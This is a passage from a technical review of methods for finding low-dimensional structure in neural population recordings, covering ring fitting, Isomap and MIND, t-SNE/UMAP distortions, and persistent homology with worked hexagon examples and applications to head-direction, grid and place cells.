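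To fit a ring, SPUD usually reduced the data to three dimensions with Isomap, using five neighbours per point. It grouped the points into 12 clusters and joined the cluster centres into a closed loop with straight segments. It then moved the corners to minimise the total distance from the points to the loop multiplied by the loop's length, which limits needless wiggles. Distance along the loop, rescaled to run from 0 to 2π, became the angle, and each population vector was assigned the angle of the nearest position on the loop. The animal's measured heading was used only after the fit, to align the angle's zero and direction.

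The recordings came from the anterodorsal nucleus of the thalamus, which has many head-direction cells. Seven mice foraged in an open space and slept before or after. In three of them, the decoded angle matched the measured heading with a root-mean-square error below 0.5 radians, or 29 degrees, and most of the detailed results come from these three. The sessions with good decoding had between 9 and 50 neurons. Tuning curves computed from the decoded angle captured 71 percent of the variance of those computed from the measured heading. The match between decoded angle and heading shows that equal turns of the head moved the population vector roughly equal distances along the ring, as a circuit that tracks heading by adding up head movements would require.

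In one session, the decoded angle accounted for about 94 percent of the covariation between neurons, compared with 75 percent for the measured heading. It also explained the firing of individual neurons significantly better in two of the three mice. SPUD's developers concluded that the decoded angle follows the animal's internal sense of direction more closely than the measured heading does. This is plausible, but the comparison favours the decoded angle. Although the test used time bins left out of the fit, the angle in each bin was still decoded partly from the spikes of the neuron it was meant to explain. Decoding the angle from only the other neurons would make the comparison fairer.

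Sleep provides a better test of whether the brain generates the ring itself, since a sleeping mouse has no view of the room to orient by. During REM sleep, the population vectors lay on nearly the same ring as in waking. They moved along it at random, with the squared change in angle growing in proportion to time. In one mouse it grew by 1.1 square radians per second, a typical drift of 60 degrees after one second. That was 20 to 50 times faster than in a model network where each neuron's noise was independent. Independent noise mostly pushes the state off the ring, so SPUD's developers attribute the drift to noise arriving through the input that normally signals head movement. They could not tell whether the thalamus sustains the ring alone or together with other areas.

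In non-REM sleep, the ring became a cone, the shape that Fadanni and colleagues found in artificial networks. The angle round the cone still corresponded to heading, and the distance from the tip corresponded to the population's overall firing rate, which rises and falls slowly in this stage. The state alternated between small random movements and sweeps at eight times the waking speed. Decoders trained on waking data had missed most of this because they assign every state to a point on the waking ring and so discard movement towards and away from the tip.

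### Do inhibitory neurons follow the same ring?

The anterodorsal nucleus sends its heading signal to the postsubiculum, a cortical area where most excitatory neurons are head-direction cells. The fast-spiking cells there inhibit their neighbours and have broad, irregular tuning curves, often with two or three peaks. In *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network*, Duszkiewicz, Orhan and colleagues (2024) used Isomap to test whether these cells also follow the internal heading signal.

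They built population vectors from the head-direction cells alone, counting spikes in 200-millisecond bins, smoothing over 400 milliseconds and taking square roots of the counts. Isomap, with 12 neighbours and three dimensions, gave a ring, and each point's angle in the first two dimensions served as a "virtual" heading. They plotted every cell's firing against this angle. In waking mice, the resulting tuning curves matched those from the measured heading for both cell types.

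Duszkiewicz and colleagues ran Isomap on population vectors from REM sleep together with an equal number from waking. The tuning curves of 317 fast-spiking cells again resembled their waking versions, far more than in a control that reversed the virtual heading in time. A weakness of the joint embedding is that waking points can help hold the REM points in a ring. But the fast-spiking cells were not used to build the ring, so the procedure could not have created their agreement with it. Their tuning evidently persists without a visible landmark, which fits other evidence in the same work that it originates from nearby head-direction cells.

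### Distances from transition probabilities

The methods so far treat two population vectors as close if their firing rates are similar. Manifold inference from neural dynamics (MIND), which Low and colleagues introduced in 2018, treats them as close if activity readily passes from one to the other. As Chung and Abbott explain, MIND defines the distance between nearby states by transition probabilities. It estimates the probability of moving from each state to every other by fitting a model to successive time bins, then takes the negative logarithm so that high probabilities become short distances. It uses shortest paths to calculate distances between states that are far apart, and a form of multidimensional scaling to assign coordinates, much as Isomap does.

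Researchers later applied MIND to hippocampal activity from seven mice. Each mouse ran down a virtual corridor while towers appeared on both sides, and had to turn at the end towards the side with more towers. The activity had an intrinsic dimension of about four to six, and cells responded jointly to position in the corridor and to the evidence so far (the difference between the two tower counts). In four mice at an earlier stage of training, with towers on one side only, the estimated dimension was 4.2, significantly lower than in the full task. The latent variables varied with position, evidence, view angle and running speed.

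The researchers also ran MIND on the pixels of the video that a mouse had watched, to check that they were not just recovering the structure of the visual scene. Brightness changed smoothly across the pixel manifold but not the neural one, while evidence, which depends on memory, appeared only on the neural manifold. They also predicted the activity of single neurons from a manifold fitted to the rest of the population, which avoids the circularity in SPUD's comparison.

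Nakai, Kitanishi and Mizuseki (2024), in *Distinct manifold encoding of navigational information in the subiculum and hippocampus*, estimated dimensions directly from firing rates, using the correlation dimension. In rats running a T-shaped maze, they found about three dimensions in CA1, part of the hippocampus, and about five in the subiculum, to which CA1 projects. Z-scoring the rates barely changed either figure. But the sessions averaged only about 20 neurons each, and Altan and colleagues needed more than 50 channels on simulated data with six dimensions. The difference between the two areas is therefore more convincing than the exact values. Those values are hard to compare with MIND's because the tasks, species and distance measures differ.

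In three-dimensional Isomap plots of the same recordings, the maze appeared as a figure of eight, with left and right arms that each lead back to the start. These three dimensions left out some information about the rat's position. When Nakai and colleagues decoded position from nine Isomap dimensions instead, the scatter of the errors fell by 9 percent in CA1 and 31 percent in the subiculum.

### Gaussian-process models

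Another approach models how the neurons would fire if the manifold had a given shape. *Manifold GPLVMs for discovering non-Euclidean latent structure in neural data* (2020) assigns each moment an unknown position on a chosen manifold, such as a ring, torus or sphere, and each neuron an unknown tuning curve over that manifold. A Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions, gives higher probability to tuning curves with similar rates at nearby positions. Distance on a ring is measured by angle, so 359 degrees is close to 1 degree. The method fits the positions and tuning curves together.

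The analyst repeats the fit with different manifolds and prefers the one that best predicts held-out activity. A ring did best in recordings from fly and mouse circuits known to track heading. The method also gives an uncertainty for each position, which a neighbour graph does not, but it can only choose among the shapes the analyst supplies. An earlier related method, P-GPLVM, adds a Gaussian process over time so that the latent variable itself changes smoothly. *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (Kong, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites its use on the curved manifolds of hippocampal place cells.

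### False links and missing links

One false link can ruin an Isomap embedding. Suppose noise puts a north-facing point next to a south-facing one in the example ring, and the graph joins them with a link one step long. The path between north and south shrinks from 49 steps to one, and the average path length over all pairs falls from 25 to 19, while east and west stay as far apart as before. Isomap then pulls the north and south sides of the ring together, turning one loop into two.

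Diffusion distance changes much less if each point has many true links. In the example, a walker at north has 20 true links besides the false one, and after four steps only about one walker in twenty has crossed. With very few links per point, this protection largely disappears. Damrich and colleagues drew 1,000 points from a noisy circle, linked each to its 15 nearest neighbours and added ten random links. The random links badly distorted the shortest-path distances but hardly affected effective resistance, another distance based on random walks.

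Analysts can look for false links by raising k gradually and plotting the average path length, which drops suddenly when a shortcut appears. They can also count how many shortest paths use each link. In the example, more than a third of all shortest paths cross the false link, far more than cross any true one. Removing outliers before building the graph also helps.

Counting loops in Isomap coordinates does not independently check the Isomap picture, because a shortcut in the neighbour graph would affect both. SPUD's developers computed persistent homology on Isomap coordinates whenever they had more than ten neurons, and Nakai and colleagues did so on three-dimensional Isomap coordinates. Nakai and colleagues found two to three loops on average in a figure of eight that should have two. The excess may have causes other than shortcuts, but repeating the count on the original population vectors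 would help to rule shortcuts out.

Too few neighbours cause the opposite problem. If the 100 points fall at random round the circle instead of evenly, some gaps are wide enough that no link crosses them. On average, there are about 13 such gaps with two neighbours per point and about two with four neighbours. With six, there are usually none. Two or more gaps split the graph into pieces, which are easy to count, although some Isomap programs keep only the largest piece without warning. A single gap is harder to notice, because the graph stays in one piece and Isomap produces an open arc. The analyst should look for a range of k over which the graph is connected and the ring stays closed without a shortcut. If there is none, the recording may be too noisy or too sparse for the method.

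### What t-SNE and UMAP distort

Maps made with t-SNE or UMAP lose information about density by design. If one point has neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3 and another has them at 10, 20 and 30, the adjustable widths cancel the difference, and the two sets of weights are identical. A tight part of the cloud and a loose one can then take up similar areas on the map. If a mouse spends half the session facing one quarter of the circle, that quarter may fill half the ring on the map. Equal lengths on the map then do not correspond to equal turns of the head, so fitting a spline to the map, as SPUD does, could give badly spaced angles.

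Distances between well-separated parts of a map mean little, because the weights between their points are close to zero however far apart they are. The program may also change the topology by cutting a ring open, since this separates only the few neighbours on either side of the cut and so raises the loss only slightly. Once the ends have drifted apart, it may never rejoin them. A torus does not fit in a plane without tearing or overlapping, so any two-dimensional map of a grid module must be wrong somewhere.

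Even so, these maps can show real structure. Damrich and colleagues took a circle of radius one in 50 dimensions and added enough noise to displace a typical point by about 1.8. Both t-SNE and UMAP still produced a loop.

The usual check, rerunning the program with a different random seed, is limited because UMAP normally starts from a Laplacian eigenmap and t-SNE often starts from the first two principal components. Every run therefore begins with the same overall arrangement and tends to keep it. Also trying random starting positions and several neighbour counts or perplexities makes the check stronger. If a ring appears from only one kind of start, it may be left over from that start, or the random starts may have got stuck in layouts that tear a real ring. Comparing the map with the data can distinguish these cases. One measure is the share of each point's original neighbours that remain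 its neighbours on the map. For the large-scale arrangement, the analyst can correlate distances on the map with path lengths through the graph.

Colouring the points by heading or position is less informative. A smooth gradient shows that neighbouring population vectors correspond to similar headings, which could be true whether the ring is torn or whole.

Claims about changing topology need particular care. *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus* used a single UMAP embedding for the activity of thousands of cells across all days of training. In one representative mouse, the embedded activity changed from separate clusters to a hub with spokes by the second day. The paper separately measured a gradual loss of correlation between the population's responses to different parts of the task, which is firmer evidence of learning than the embedding.

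An analyst can also use the neighbour weights without drawing a map. To study grid cells, Gardner et al. and Hermansen et al. converted UMAP's weights into distances and applied persistent homology to them, which avoided the distortions of embedding a torus in two dimensions.

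## Detecting loops and cavities with persistent homology

Persistent homology needs only the distances between population vectors, and it records the range of scales over which each hole lasts. The distances can be Euclidean, cosine or taken from a neighbour graph. Curto and Sanderson point out that any symmetric matrix will work, including a correlation matrix if the analyst starts from the highest values instead of the lowest.

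### The Vietoris–Rips complex

A finite set of points has no holes, so the method first fills in the space between nearby points. It does this with simplices, which are points, edges, triangles, solid tetrahedra and their counterparts with more corners. A simplicial complex is a collection of simplices that includes every face of each member. The Vietoris–Rips complex at scale ε contains a simplex for every group of points whose pairwise distances are at most ε. Two such points give an edge, three a filled triangle and four a solid tetrahedron. As ε grows, the complex gains simplices and never loses any.

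Persistent homology can be worked out by hand for six points at the corners of a regular hexagon of side 1. Adjacent corners are 1 apart, corners with one other corner between them are √3 (about 1.73) apart, and opposite corners are 2 apart, so the complex changes only at those three scales.

| Scale ε | Edges | Triangles | Tetrahedra | b₀ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
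| From 1 to just below √3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| From √3 to just below 2 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and above | 15 | 20 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Cycles that bound nothing

The Betti numbers in the table are computed with linear algebra. A chain is a sum of simplices of the same dimension. The simplest version uses arithmetic modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0 and each simplex is either in the chain or not. The boundary of an edge is its two endpoints, and the boundary of a triangle is its three edges. The boundary matrix ∂ₖ has a column for each k-dimensional simplex and a row for each simplex one dimension lower, with a 1 wherever the row's simplex is a face of the column's.

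A cycle is a chain whose boundary is zero. The six sides of the hexagon form a cycle, because each corner belongs to two sides and so cancels. The three edges of a filled triangle also form a cycle, but that cycle is the boundary of something in the complex and so does not surround a hole. Homology counts the cycles that are not boundaries, and treats two cycles as the same if they differ by a boundary. In terms of the matrices,

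bₖ = (number of k-simplices − rank ∂ₖ) − rank ∂ₖ₊₁.

The bracket is the number of independent cycles, and the last term is the number of those that are boundaries. Between scales 1 and √3, the hexagon has six edges and ∂₁ has rank 5, which leaves one cycle. There are no triangles to fill it, so b₁ = 1. Between √3 and 2, there are 12 edges and therefore seven independent cycles, but ∂₂ now has rank 7, so b₁ = 0. The rank is 7 rather than 8 because the eight triangles form a closed surface, which has zero boundary. There are no tetrahedra to fill this surface, so b₂ = 1.

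### Pairing births with deaths

Counting holes separately at each scale does not show whether a loop at one scale is the same as a loop at the next. To track holes across scales, the algorithm lists all the simplices in order of the scale at which they enter, with every face ahead of the simplices it belongs to. It then processes the columns of the boundary matrix from left to right. The lowest 1 in a column marks the face in that column that entered last. If an earlier column has its lowest 1 in the same row, the algorithm adds that column to the current one, modulo 2. It repeats this step until no earlier column has its lowest 1 in the same row as the current column, or the current column contains only zeros.

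An empty column means that the simplex created a hole when it entered. Otherwise, the simplex filled the hole created by the simplex in the row of the column's lowest 1. Each such pair gives one bar, which runs from the scale where the hole appears to the scale where it fills.

For the hexagon, we number the corners 1 to 6 and take the sides in the order 12, 23, 34, 45, 56, 16. The columns for the first five sides have their lowest 1s in rows 2 to 6, so each of these sides joins a separate point to the rest, and five of the six component bars end at scale 1. The column for side 16 also has its lowest 1 in row 6. Adding the columns for 56, 45, 34, 23 and 12 to it in turn changes all its entries to 0, so side 16 creates a loop.

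At scale √3, six longer edges enter, in the order 13, 24, 35, 46, 15, 26, along with eight triangles. Six of the triangles are thin, such as 123, which has two sides of the hexagon and one long edge. Each thin triangle immediately fills the loop that its long edge created, and the algorithm discards these bars of zero length. The other two triangles, 135 and 246, are large. Adding the columns for 156, 345 and 123 to the column for 135 replaces its three edges with the six sides of the hexagon, and the lowest 1 is now in the row for side 16. Triangle 135 therefore fills the loop that side 16 created. The column for 246 also reduces to the six sides, and adding the reduced column for 135 empties it. Triangle 246 therefore creates a cavity, which is the inside of an octahedron with the eight triangles as its faces. At scale 2, edges join opposite corners, and the tetrahedra that enter fill the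 cavity.

The barcode thus has six component bars, five that end at 1 and one that never ends, along with a loop bar from 1 to 1.73 and a cavity bar from 1.73 to 2. A persistence diagram plots each bar as a point, with its start on one axis and its end on the other. Sources define scale differently. Otter, Porter and colleagues (2015), in *A Roadmap for the Computation of Persistent Homology*, use half the pairwise distance, which would halve all these numbers.

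### What a bar is evidence for

The hexagon's corners lie on a circle, which has no cavity, yet the barcode contains a cavity bar. The calculation is correct, because the complex is the surface of an octahedron at the scales that bar spans. A bar describes the complex, and inferring the manifold's shape from it takes a further argument. Curto and Sanderson apply the same steps to six points placed irregularly around a ring and get a loop but no cavity, so a sample this small does not always produce one.

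Whether more data removes such artifacts depends on the exact shape being sampled. Adamaszek and Adams (2015), in *The Vietoris-Rips complexes of a circle*, showed that the loop in a full circle lasts until the scale reaches a third of the circumference, measured along the arc. In straight-line distance this is √3 times the radius, the same as for the hexagon. The complex then takes the form of a three-dimensional sphere, then a five-dimensional one and so on, before all the holes fill. No ordinary cavity lasts over a range of scales. But Adams, Chowdhury and colleagues (2018), in *Vietoris-Rips Complexes of Regular Polygons*, showed that if the points come from the outline of a regular hexagon, a sample of any density can have a cavity over a range of scales, and some samples have many.

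Theorems guarantee the correct holes for a smooth closed manifold if the sample is dense enough and the scale is small enough. How small depends on the manifold's geometry, which the analyst does not know in advance. Holes that appear at small scales are therefore better evidence than holes that appear only at large scales. Whether the bars overlap also matters. A well-sampled torus should have both its loops and its cavity over some shared range of scales, but in the hexagon the cavity begins exactly where the loop ends.

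The length of a bar depends on how the analyst measures distance. Squaring every distance in the hexagon keeps the simplices in the same order, so the pairing doesn't change, but the loop bar now runs from 1 to 3 and the cavity bar from 3 to 4. The loop bar is then twice as long as the cavity bar, instead of 2.7 times as long. Deciding how long a bar must be to count as a real feature requires a comparison with null models.

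### Stability and outliers

Small errors in the data cause only small changes in the barcode. The bottleneck distance between two barcodes is the largest error that remains when their bars are matched as well as possible, with some left unmatched if necessary. The error for a matched pair is the larger shift of its two endpoints, and the error for an unmatched bar is half its length. The stability theorem bounds this distance by twice the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two point clouds remain when one lies over the other as closely as possible.

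If no point moves by more than δ, no pairwise distance changes by more than 2δ. The endpoints of each bar then shift by at most 2δ, so only bars of length 4δ or less can disappear. The hexagon's loop bar, of length 0.73, survives if every point moves by less than 0.18. The cavity bar is an artifact, but it also survives if every point moves by less than 0.067.

The theorem gives little protection against outliers, because its bound depends on the largest displacement, not on how many points are out of place. Suppose the recording adds one stray point at the centre of the hexagon, at distance 1 from every corner. At scale 1, the six sides enter together with six triangles that fill the hexagon, so the loop never appears. On a densely sampled ring of radius 1, the same stray point would end the loop bar at 1 instead of 1.73. The theorem allows both changes, because the stray point is 1 away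 from the nearest original point and endpoints can therefore shift by up to 2. In a neural recording, a moment of near-silence could have a similar effect if its point lies inside the ring.

*Stability of 2-Parameter Persistent Homology* (2020) calls Vietoris–Rips barcodes "notoriously unstable to outliers" and says they can miss structure in the densest parts of a cloud. A few sparse points may fill a hole before it has persisted long enough to stand out. Some remedies change how distance is measured. *Intrinsic persistent homology via density-based metric learning* (2020) tests several distances on 1,500 noisy points from a trefoil knot, a closed curve that should have one loop. With Euclidean distance, the barcode had four prominent loops because the knot passes close to itself. A nearest-neighbour distance gave the correct single loop, but adding ten outliers raised the number to four.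 The Fermat distance, which makes paths through sparse regions long, gave one loop even with the outliers. *Robust Persistence Diagrams using Reproducing Kernels* (2020) lists other methods that give isolated points less weight or use the diffusion distance.

### The cost of the calculation

The number of neurons affects only the time needed to compute the distances. The number of points matters far more, because finding cavities may require every group of four points. A thousand points have 166 million possible triangles and 41 billion possible tetrahedra, and multiplying the number of points by ten multiplies the number of tetrahedra by about ten thousand. An hour of recording in 50-millisecond bins gives 72,000 points and more than 10¹⁸ possible tetrahedra. In the worst case, the time to reduce the matrix grows as the cube of the number of simplices, but reduction is usually much faster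 because most entries are zero. Finding holes of each higher dimension requires simplices with one more corner, so analysts rarely look beyond cavities.

Ripser, perhaps the most widely used program, reduces this computation in several ways. It computes cohomology, which means working with the transposed boundary matrix. According to *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (2020), looking for cavities this way needs a column for each triangle instead of each tetrahedron. For a thousand points, that is at most 166 million columns instead of 41 billion. *Ripser* (2019) describes a shortcut that skips pairs that can be identified without any reduction, such as the hexagon's long edges and thin triangles. The calculation can also stop once the scale is large enough to connect one point to all the others, since no holes remain after that.

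Analysts usually have to use a subset of the points. A common way to choose them is farthest-point sampling, which starts with one point and repeatedly adds the point farthest from all those chosen so far. If every point in the recording is within δ of a chosen point, or landmark, the stability theorem limits the shift of any bar's endpoints to 2δ. The landmarks are also more evenly spread than the original points. However, the method picks outliers early because they are far from the other points, so it is safer to remove outliers before subsampling than afterwards.

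Another option is to use a smaller complex. Witness complexes have only landmarks as corners and use the remaining points to determine which landmarks to connect. Otter and colleagues note that these complexes can recover curves and surfaces but may fail for manifolds of three or more dimensions, such as a 3-torus. Complexes based on the Delaunay triangulation, which divides space into simplices with the data points as corners, are small in two or three dimensions but far too large in fifty. One of them, the Delaunay–Rips complex, also lacks the stability guarantee. *Delaunay-Rips filtration* (2025) shows how its barcode can change abruptly when points lie in special positions, such as on a common circle.

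### From a loop to an angle

A loop bar shows that there is a loop but not where each population vector lies on it. de Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson (2009), in *Persistent Cohomology and Circular Coordinates*, solved this with persistent cohomology, which gives the same bars and also a cocycle for each loop. A cocycle assigns a number to every edge, and the number changes sign if the edge is followed in the opposite direction. On every triangle abc, the numbers for ab and bc must add up to the number for ac. One can picture the cocycle as a cut across the ring, with each edge's number giving how many times the edge crosses the cut and in which direction.

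Between scales 1 and √3, the hexagon has no triangles, so any choice of numbers for its sides is a cocycle. One such cocycle assigns 1 to the step from corner 6 to corner 1 and 0 to the other five sides, which gives a total of 1 around the hexagon. If the numbers were differences between values assigned to the corners, the total would be 0, so this cocycle detects the loop.

The numbers must be integers, because the total around any closed path has to be a whole number of turns. Otherwise a point's angle would depend on the path taken to reach it. But the barcode calculation involves division, and dividing one integer by another doesn't always give an integer. De Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson therefore calculate with remainders modulo a prime, for which division always works, and suggest using 47. They then replace each remainder with the matching integer closest to zero, so that 46 becomes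 −1. If the triangle rule then fails, it fails by a multiple of 47, and solving linear equations usually repairs it. None of their examples needed this repair. In rare cases the topology makes the repair impossible, and the analyst has to start again with another prime.

An integer cocycle concentrates the whole turn at the cut, so the last step spreads it out. The analyst chooses a value f for each point to minimise

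Σ [α(ab) + f(b) − f(a)]²,

where α is the cocycle and the sum runs over all edges ab. This is an ordinary least-squares problem. The fractional part of f, multiplied by 360 degrees, is the point's circular coordinate. In the hexagon, the solution gives every side a sixth of a turn, and the corners get the angles 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees. As with Isomap, the zero point and the direction of increase are arbitrary.

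De Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson tested the method on 400 points from a noisy circle. At scale 0.4 there was one loop, and its coordinate closely matched the true angle. At 0.14 there were several, and the coordinate for a short-lived one made most of its turn around a small gap in the data. The analyst should therefore choose a long bar and a scale at which few short-lived loops remain. For 400 points from a torus, the method recovered both angles almost perfectly. Plotting two coordinates against each other helps identify the shape. On a torus the points fill the whole square, since every combination of angles occurs. For two circles that touch at one point, each coordinate is nearly constant while the other varies, so the plot forms a cross.

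Uneven sampling distorts the angles. If an animal spends twice as much time facing one half of the circle as the other, the points in that half are twice as dense and have about four times as many short edges between them. The sum of squares then penalises change there four times as heavily, so the least-squares solution gives that half of the ring only 72 degrees instead of 180. Choosing landmarks by farthest-point sampling reduces the distortion by evening out the density. The remaining points still need angles, which can be calculated with the formulas in *Sparse Circular Coordinates via Principal ℤ-Bundles* (2018). *Circular Coordinates for Density-Robust Analysis* (2023) develops a variant of the circular-coordinates method to reduce the same distortion.

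A torus presents a further difficulty, because its two loops can be chosen in more than one way. If θ₁ and θ₂ are valid coordinates, then so are θ₁ and θ₁ + θ₂, and the algorithm may return either pair. *Toroidal Coordinates* (2022) presents a method that searches for whole-number combinations of the original coordinates that are as little correlated as possible. Less correlated coordinates are easier to interpret, but they add no evidence that the shape is a torus.

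### Different shapes with the same barcode

A barcode with one lasting component, two long loop bars and one long cavity bar fits both a torus and a sphere with two loops of wire attached, because they have the same Betti numbers. If the arithmetic is modulo 2, it also fits a Klein bottle, a closed one-sided surface made by joining the ends of a tube with one end reversed. Otter and colleagues note that the Klein bottle's Betti numbers are 1, 2, 1 modulo 2 but 1, 1, 0 modulo any other prime. Repeating the calculation modulo 3 therefore distinguishes it from a torus, but no choice of prime distinguishes the sphere with two loops from a torus.

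Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou (2025), in *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?*, distinguish a torus from a sphere with two loops attached by multiplying cocycles. The cup product of two loop cocycles α and β assigns the number α(ab)β(bc) to each triangle abc, with the corners in a fixed order. If α and β are cuts across the two loops of a torus, the cuts cross once, so the product is non-trivial and detects the cavity. On the sphere, each cut is a single point on one of the attached loops, so the cuts never meet and the product is trivial. The cup-length is the largest number of cocycles whose product is non-trivial, which is 2 for the torus and 1 for the sphere with two loops. Persistent cup-length records the range of scales over which the product remains non-trivial.

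In simulations, both shapes' barcodes had the expected two loops and one cavity, but only the torus had a cup-length of 2. The cup product also identifies which cavity belongs to the torus. When Ivshina and colleagues attached a sphere to a torus, the longest cavity bar came from the sphere, and the product of the two loops matched the second-longest. The method fails when there is enough noise. On a torus with radii of 5 and 2, it succeeded in every trial with Gaussian noise of standard deviation up to 0.2. At 0.3, it failed in every trial with 150 landmarks but succeeded in 80 percent with 250.

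Ivshina and colleagues then reanalysed Gardner and colleagues' grid-cell data, 27 recordings of modules in different environments and stages of sleep. They used the original preprocessing, which reduced each recording to 1,200 points in six dimensions, and took 500 points as landmarks. They found a cup-length of 2 in 17 recordings, whereas in the earlier analysis, 24 had barcodes consistent with a torus.

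In two of the ten recordings that failed the new test, the barcode had two long loop bars and a long cavity bar, but the cavity appeared only after the longest-lasting loop had filled. The three features never existed at the same scale, so they could not have formed a torus. Counting the long bars would not have revealed this. The other eight failures are harder to interpret. Ivshina and colleagues suggest that they may be due to too few cells (one module had only 72), modules that mix different kinds of cell, or the subsampling. A failed test is therefore weak evidence against a torus, especially since fewer than half of the points served as landmarks.

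A positive result also depends on their theorem's assumption that the space is a connected, closed, orientable surface. For such a surface, a cup-length of 2 implies either a torus or several tori joined together, and the number of loops can distinguish these, since two joined tori have four. But the program works modulo 2, where a Klein bottle also has two loops with a non-trivial product, so excluding one still requires computing the barcode modulo an odd prime.

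## Rings and spheres found in neural recordings

Persistent homology had produced several results from neural recordings before the grid-cell torus, and others have followed. In some, each point represents neural activity at one moment, while in others each point represents a neuron and a loop describes how the neurons relate to one another.

### Circles and spheres in visual cortex

*Topological analysis of population activity in visual cortex* (Singh, Memoli and colleagues, 2008) applied persistent homology to recordings from the primary visual cortex (V1) of macaque monkeys. Another group had reported that V1 passes through much the same states with and without a stimulus. Carlsson, a member of the team, explains in the project report *Algebraic Topology and Neuroscientific Data* (2009) that they could not reproduce that finding and turned to topology instead. The team's arrays had 96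 electrodes, but they analysed only a much smaller set of highly active neurons.

The team built witness complexes from many choices of landmarks and counted how often the Betti numbers matched those of a circle (1, 1, 0) or a sphere (1, 0, 1). According to Carlsson, circles and spheres were about equally common while the monkey viewed a grey screen, but circles were much more common during a movie. Singh and colleagues instead stress the similarity between the two conditions and call the activity consistent with a sphere, which is an odd summary of the movie data if circles were much more common there.

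For comparison, the team simulated spikes from a Poisson model, in which spikes occur at random at a given rate. The simulated data rarely had loops or cavities, so the real activity was not random in that sense. This difference is weak evidence for a sphere in particular, because real neurons share fluctuations in overall activity, and a model without them may differ from the data whatever the manifold's shape. Runs with different landmarks also reuse the same recording, so a hundred runs that give a sphere are not independent observations.

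Singh and colleagues suggest that a sphere could arise from how V1 maps an edge's tilt together with its spatial frequency, or fineness of detail. Tilt is circular and frequency runs from low to high, so together they form a cylinder. If responses stop depending on tilt at the lowest and highest frequencies, each end of the cylinder shrinks to a point and the surface becomes a sphere.

### An angle recovered without behaviour

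In *Decoding of neural data using cohomological feature extraction*, Rybakken, Baas and Dunn (2017) studied head-direction cells, for which they knew what shape to expect. The recordings came from the anterodorsal nucleus and the postsubiculum of seven freely moving mice. The session they describe in most detail had 62 neurons.

They smoothed each spike train with a Gaussian one second wide, rescaled it to run from zero to one, and sampled it every 25.6 milliseconds. They used PCA to reduce each population vector to six numbers, then thinned the cloud to 100 points and moved these towards its densest parts to reduce noise. They used the longest loop bar to give each of the 100 points a circular coordinate, and assigned every moment in the recording the angle of the nearest point.

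The standard circular coordinate often worked badly because the edges were unevenly spread around the ring. Rybakken and colleagues therefore gave extra weight to edges that many short closed paths around the loop had to pass through, which spread the coordinate's full turn more evenly around the ring.

One second of smoothing is coarse for a moving head, so they used this first angle only to select neurons that carried more than 0.2 bits per second of information about it. They then repeated the procedure with those neurons and a 250-millisecond Gaussian. The information measure grows with firing rate, so a neuron averaging 20 spikes per second qualifies if its rate varies sinusoidally by about 17 percent either side of the mean. The selection also biases the second pass toward whatever ring the first one found, because it drops the neurons that do not follow that ring.

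Rybakken and colleagues used the measured heading only at the end, when they rotated the decoded angle to fit it. The two agree closely in their plots, but the researchers report no average error in degrees. For comparison, the four supervised networks in *A Topological Deep Learning Framework for Neural Spike Decoding* (2022), which were trained on measured headings, had average errors of 11 to 18 degrees using 22 head-direction cells from the same session.

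Rybakken and colleagues also found 90 moments, averaging two seconds each, when the decoded angle explained the spikes better than the measured heading did. Together they make up about three minutes of a 30 to 40 minute recording. The deviations went clockwise in some parts of the box and anticlockwise in others, so random drift alone is unlikely to explain them. The mouse's internal sense of direction may have been distorted near certain places, or the cells may follow something close to heading, such as gaze. Tracking errors could also contribute. As with SPUD, the comparison favours the decoded angle because it was computed from the same spikes it is used to explain.

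Rybakken and colleagues also used the procedure to look for further variables. They predicted each neuron's firing from the decoded angle, subtracted the prediction and analysed what remained. They found no second loop, but one principal axis had more variance than in time-shifted data, and position along it correlated with the mouse's speed. After they also removed the effects of speed and turning rate, the remainder looked close to random.

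The main weakness is that taking the longest bar as the loop always yields an angle, even though no bar stood out clearly in some recordings. Without the measured heading, an analyst would have had little reason to trust the angles from those sessions. Rybakken and colleagues also chose the denoising settings by trial and error.

### Holes in the correlation matrix

Giusti, Pastalkova and colleagues (2015), in *Clique topology reveals intrinsic geometric structure in neural correlations*, used the rows of the data matrix as points instead of the columns, so each point is a neuron. Two neurons are close if they tend to fire within a second of each other. Place cells with neighbouring firing fields do this often and cells with distant fields rarely do, so the correlations should reflect the layout of the fields.

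The method, clique topology, starts with no links between neurons and links pairs in order from most to least correlated until every pair is linked. At each stage it fills in every clique, a group of neurons all linked to one another, and counts the holes. A Betti curve plots one Betti number against the edge density, the fraction of pairs linked so far.

Only the ranking of the correlations affects this curve. Suppose Aᵢⱼ measures how close the fields of neurons i and j are, and the measured correlation is Cᵢⱼ = f(Aᵢⱼ), where f is an unknown increasing function. Neuron pairs then have the same ranking in A and C, so their links enter in the same order and the graph at each density is the same for both matrices. In the hexagon example from the previous section, squaring the distances changed the lengths of the bars. But measured by edge density, the loop lasts from 6/15 to 12/15 and the cavity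 from 12/15 to 1, with or without the squaring.

Applying an increasing function to every entry of a matrix preserves its Betti curves but can change how many of its eigenvalues are nonzero. Giusti and colleagues applied f(x) = (x − 0.2)³ to every entry of a 100 × 100 matrix with four nonzero eigenvalues and got a matrix with many nonzero eigenvalues. The Betti curves are only guaranteed to stay the same if the same function applies to every pair of neurons. Noise, or a distortion that affects some neurons more than others, can change the ranking of the entries, which determines the curves.

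Random and geometric matrices have different Betti curves. In a random matrix, the peak number of holes rises from loops to cavities to three-dimensional holes. Giusti and colleagues made geometric matrices by scattering points evenly in a cube and ranking the pairs by distance. These matrices have far fewer holes, and the peak number falls with dimension, because of the triangle inequality. If neuron x is close to y and y is close to z, then x and z cannot be far apart, so triangles fill in quickly.

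One study analysed 18 recordings from area CA1 of the rat hippocampus, each with 60 to 88 neurons. The area under each Betti curve was consistent with geometric matrices in eight of nine recordings from rats exploring a box, all five from rats running in a wheel, and three of four from REM sleep.

Several controls help to interpret the result for exploration:

- Shuffling the correlations in one recording raised the Betti curves about tenfold.
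- Random matrices that kept each neuron's overall level of correlation also looked random, so the structure does not come from some neurons simply being more correlated with the whole population.
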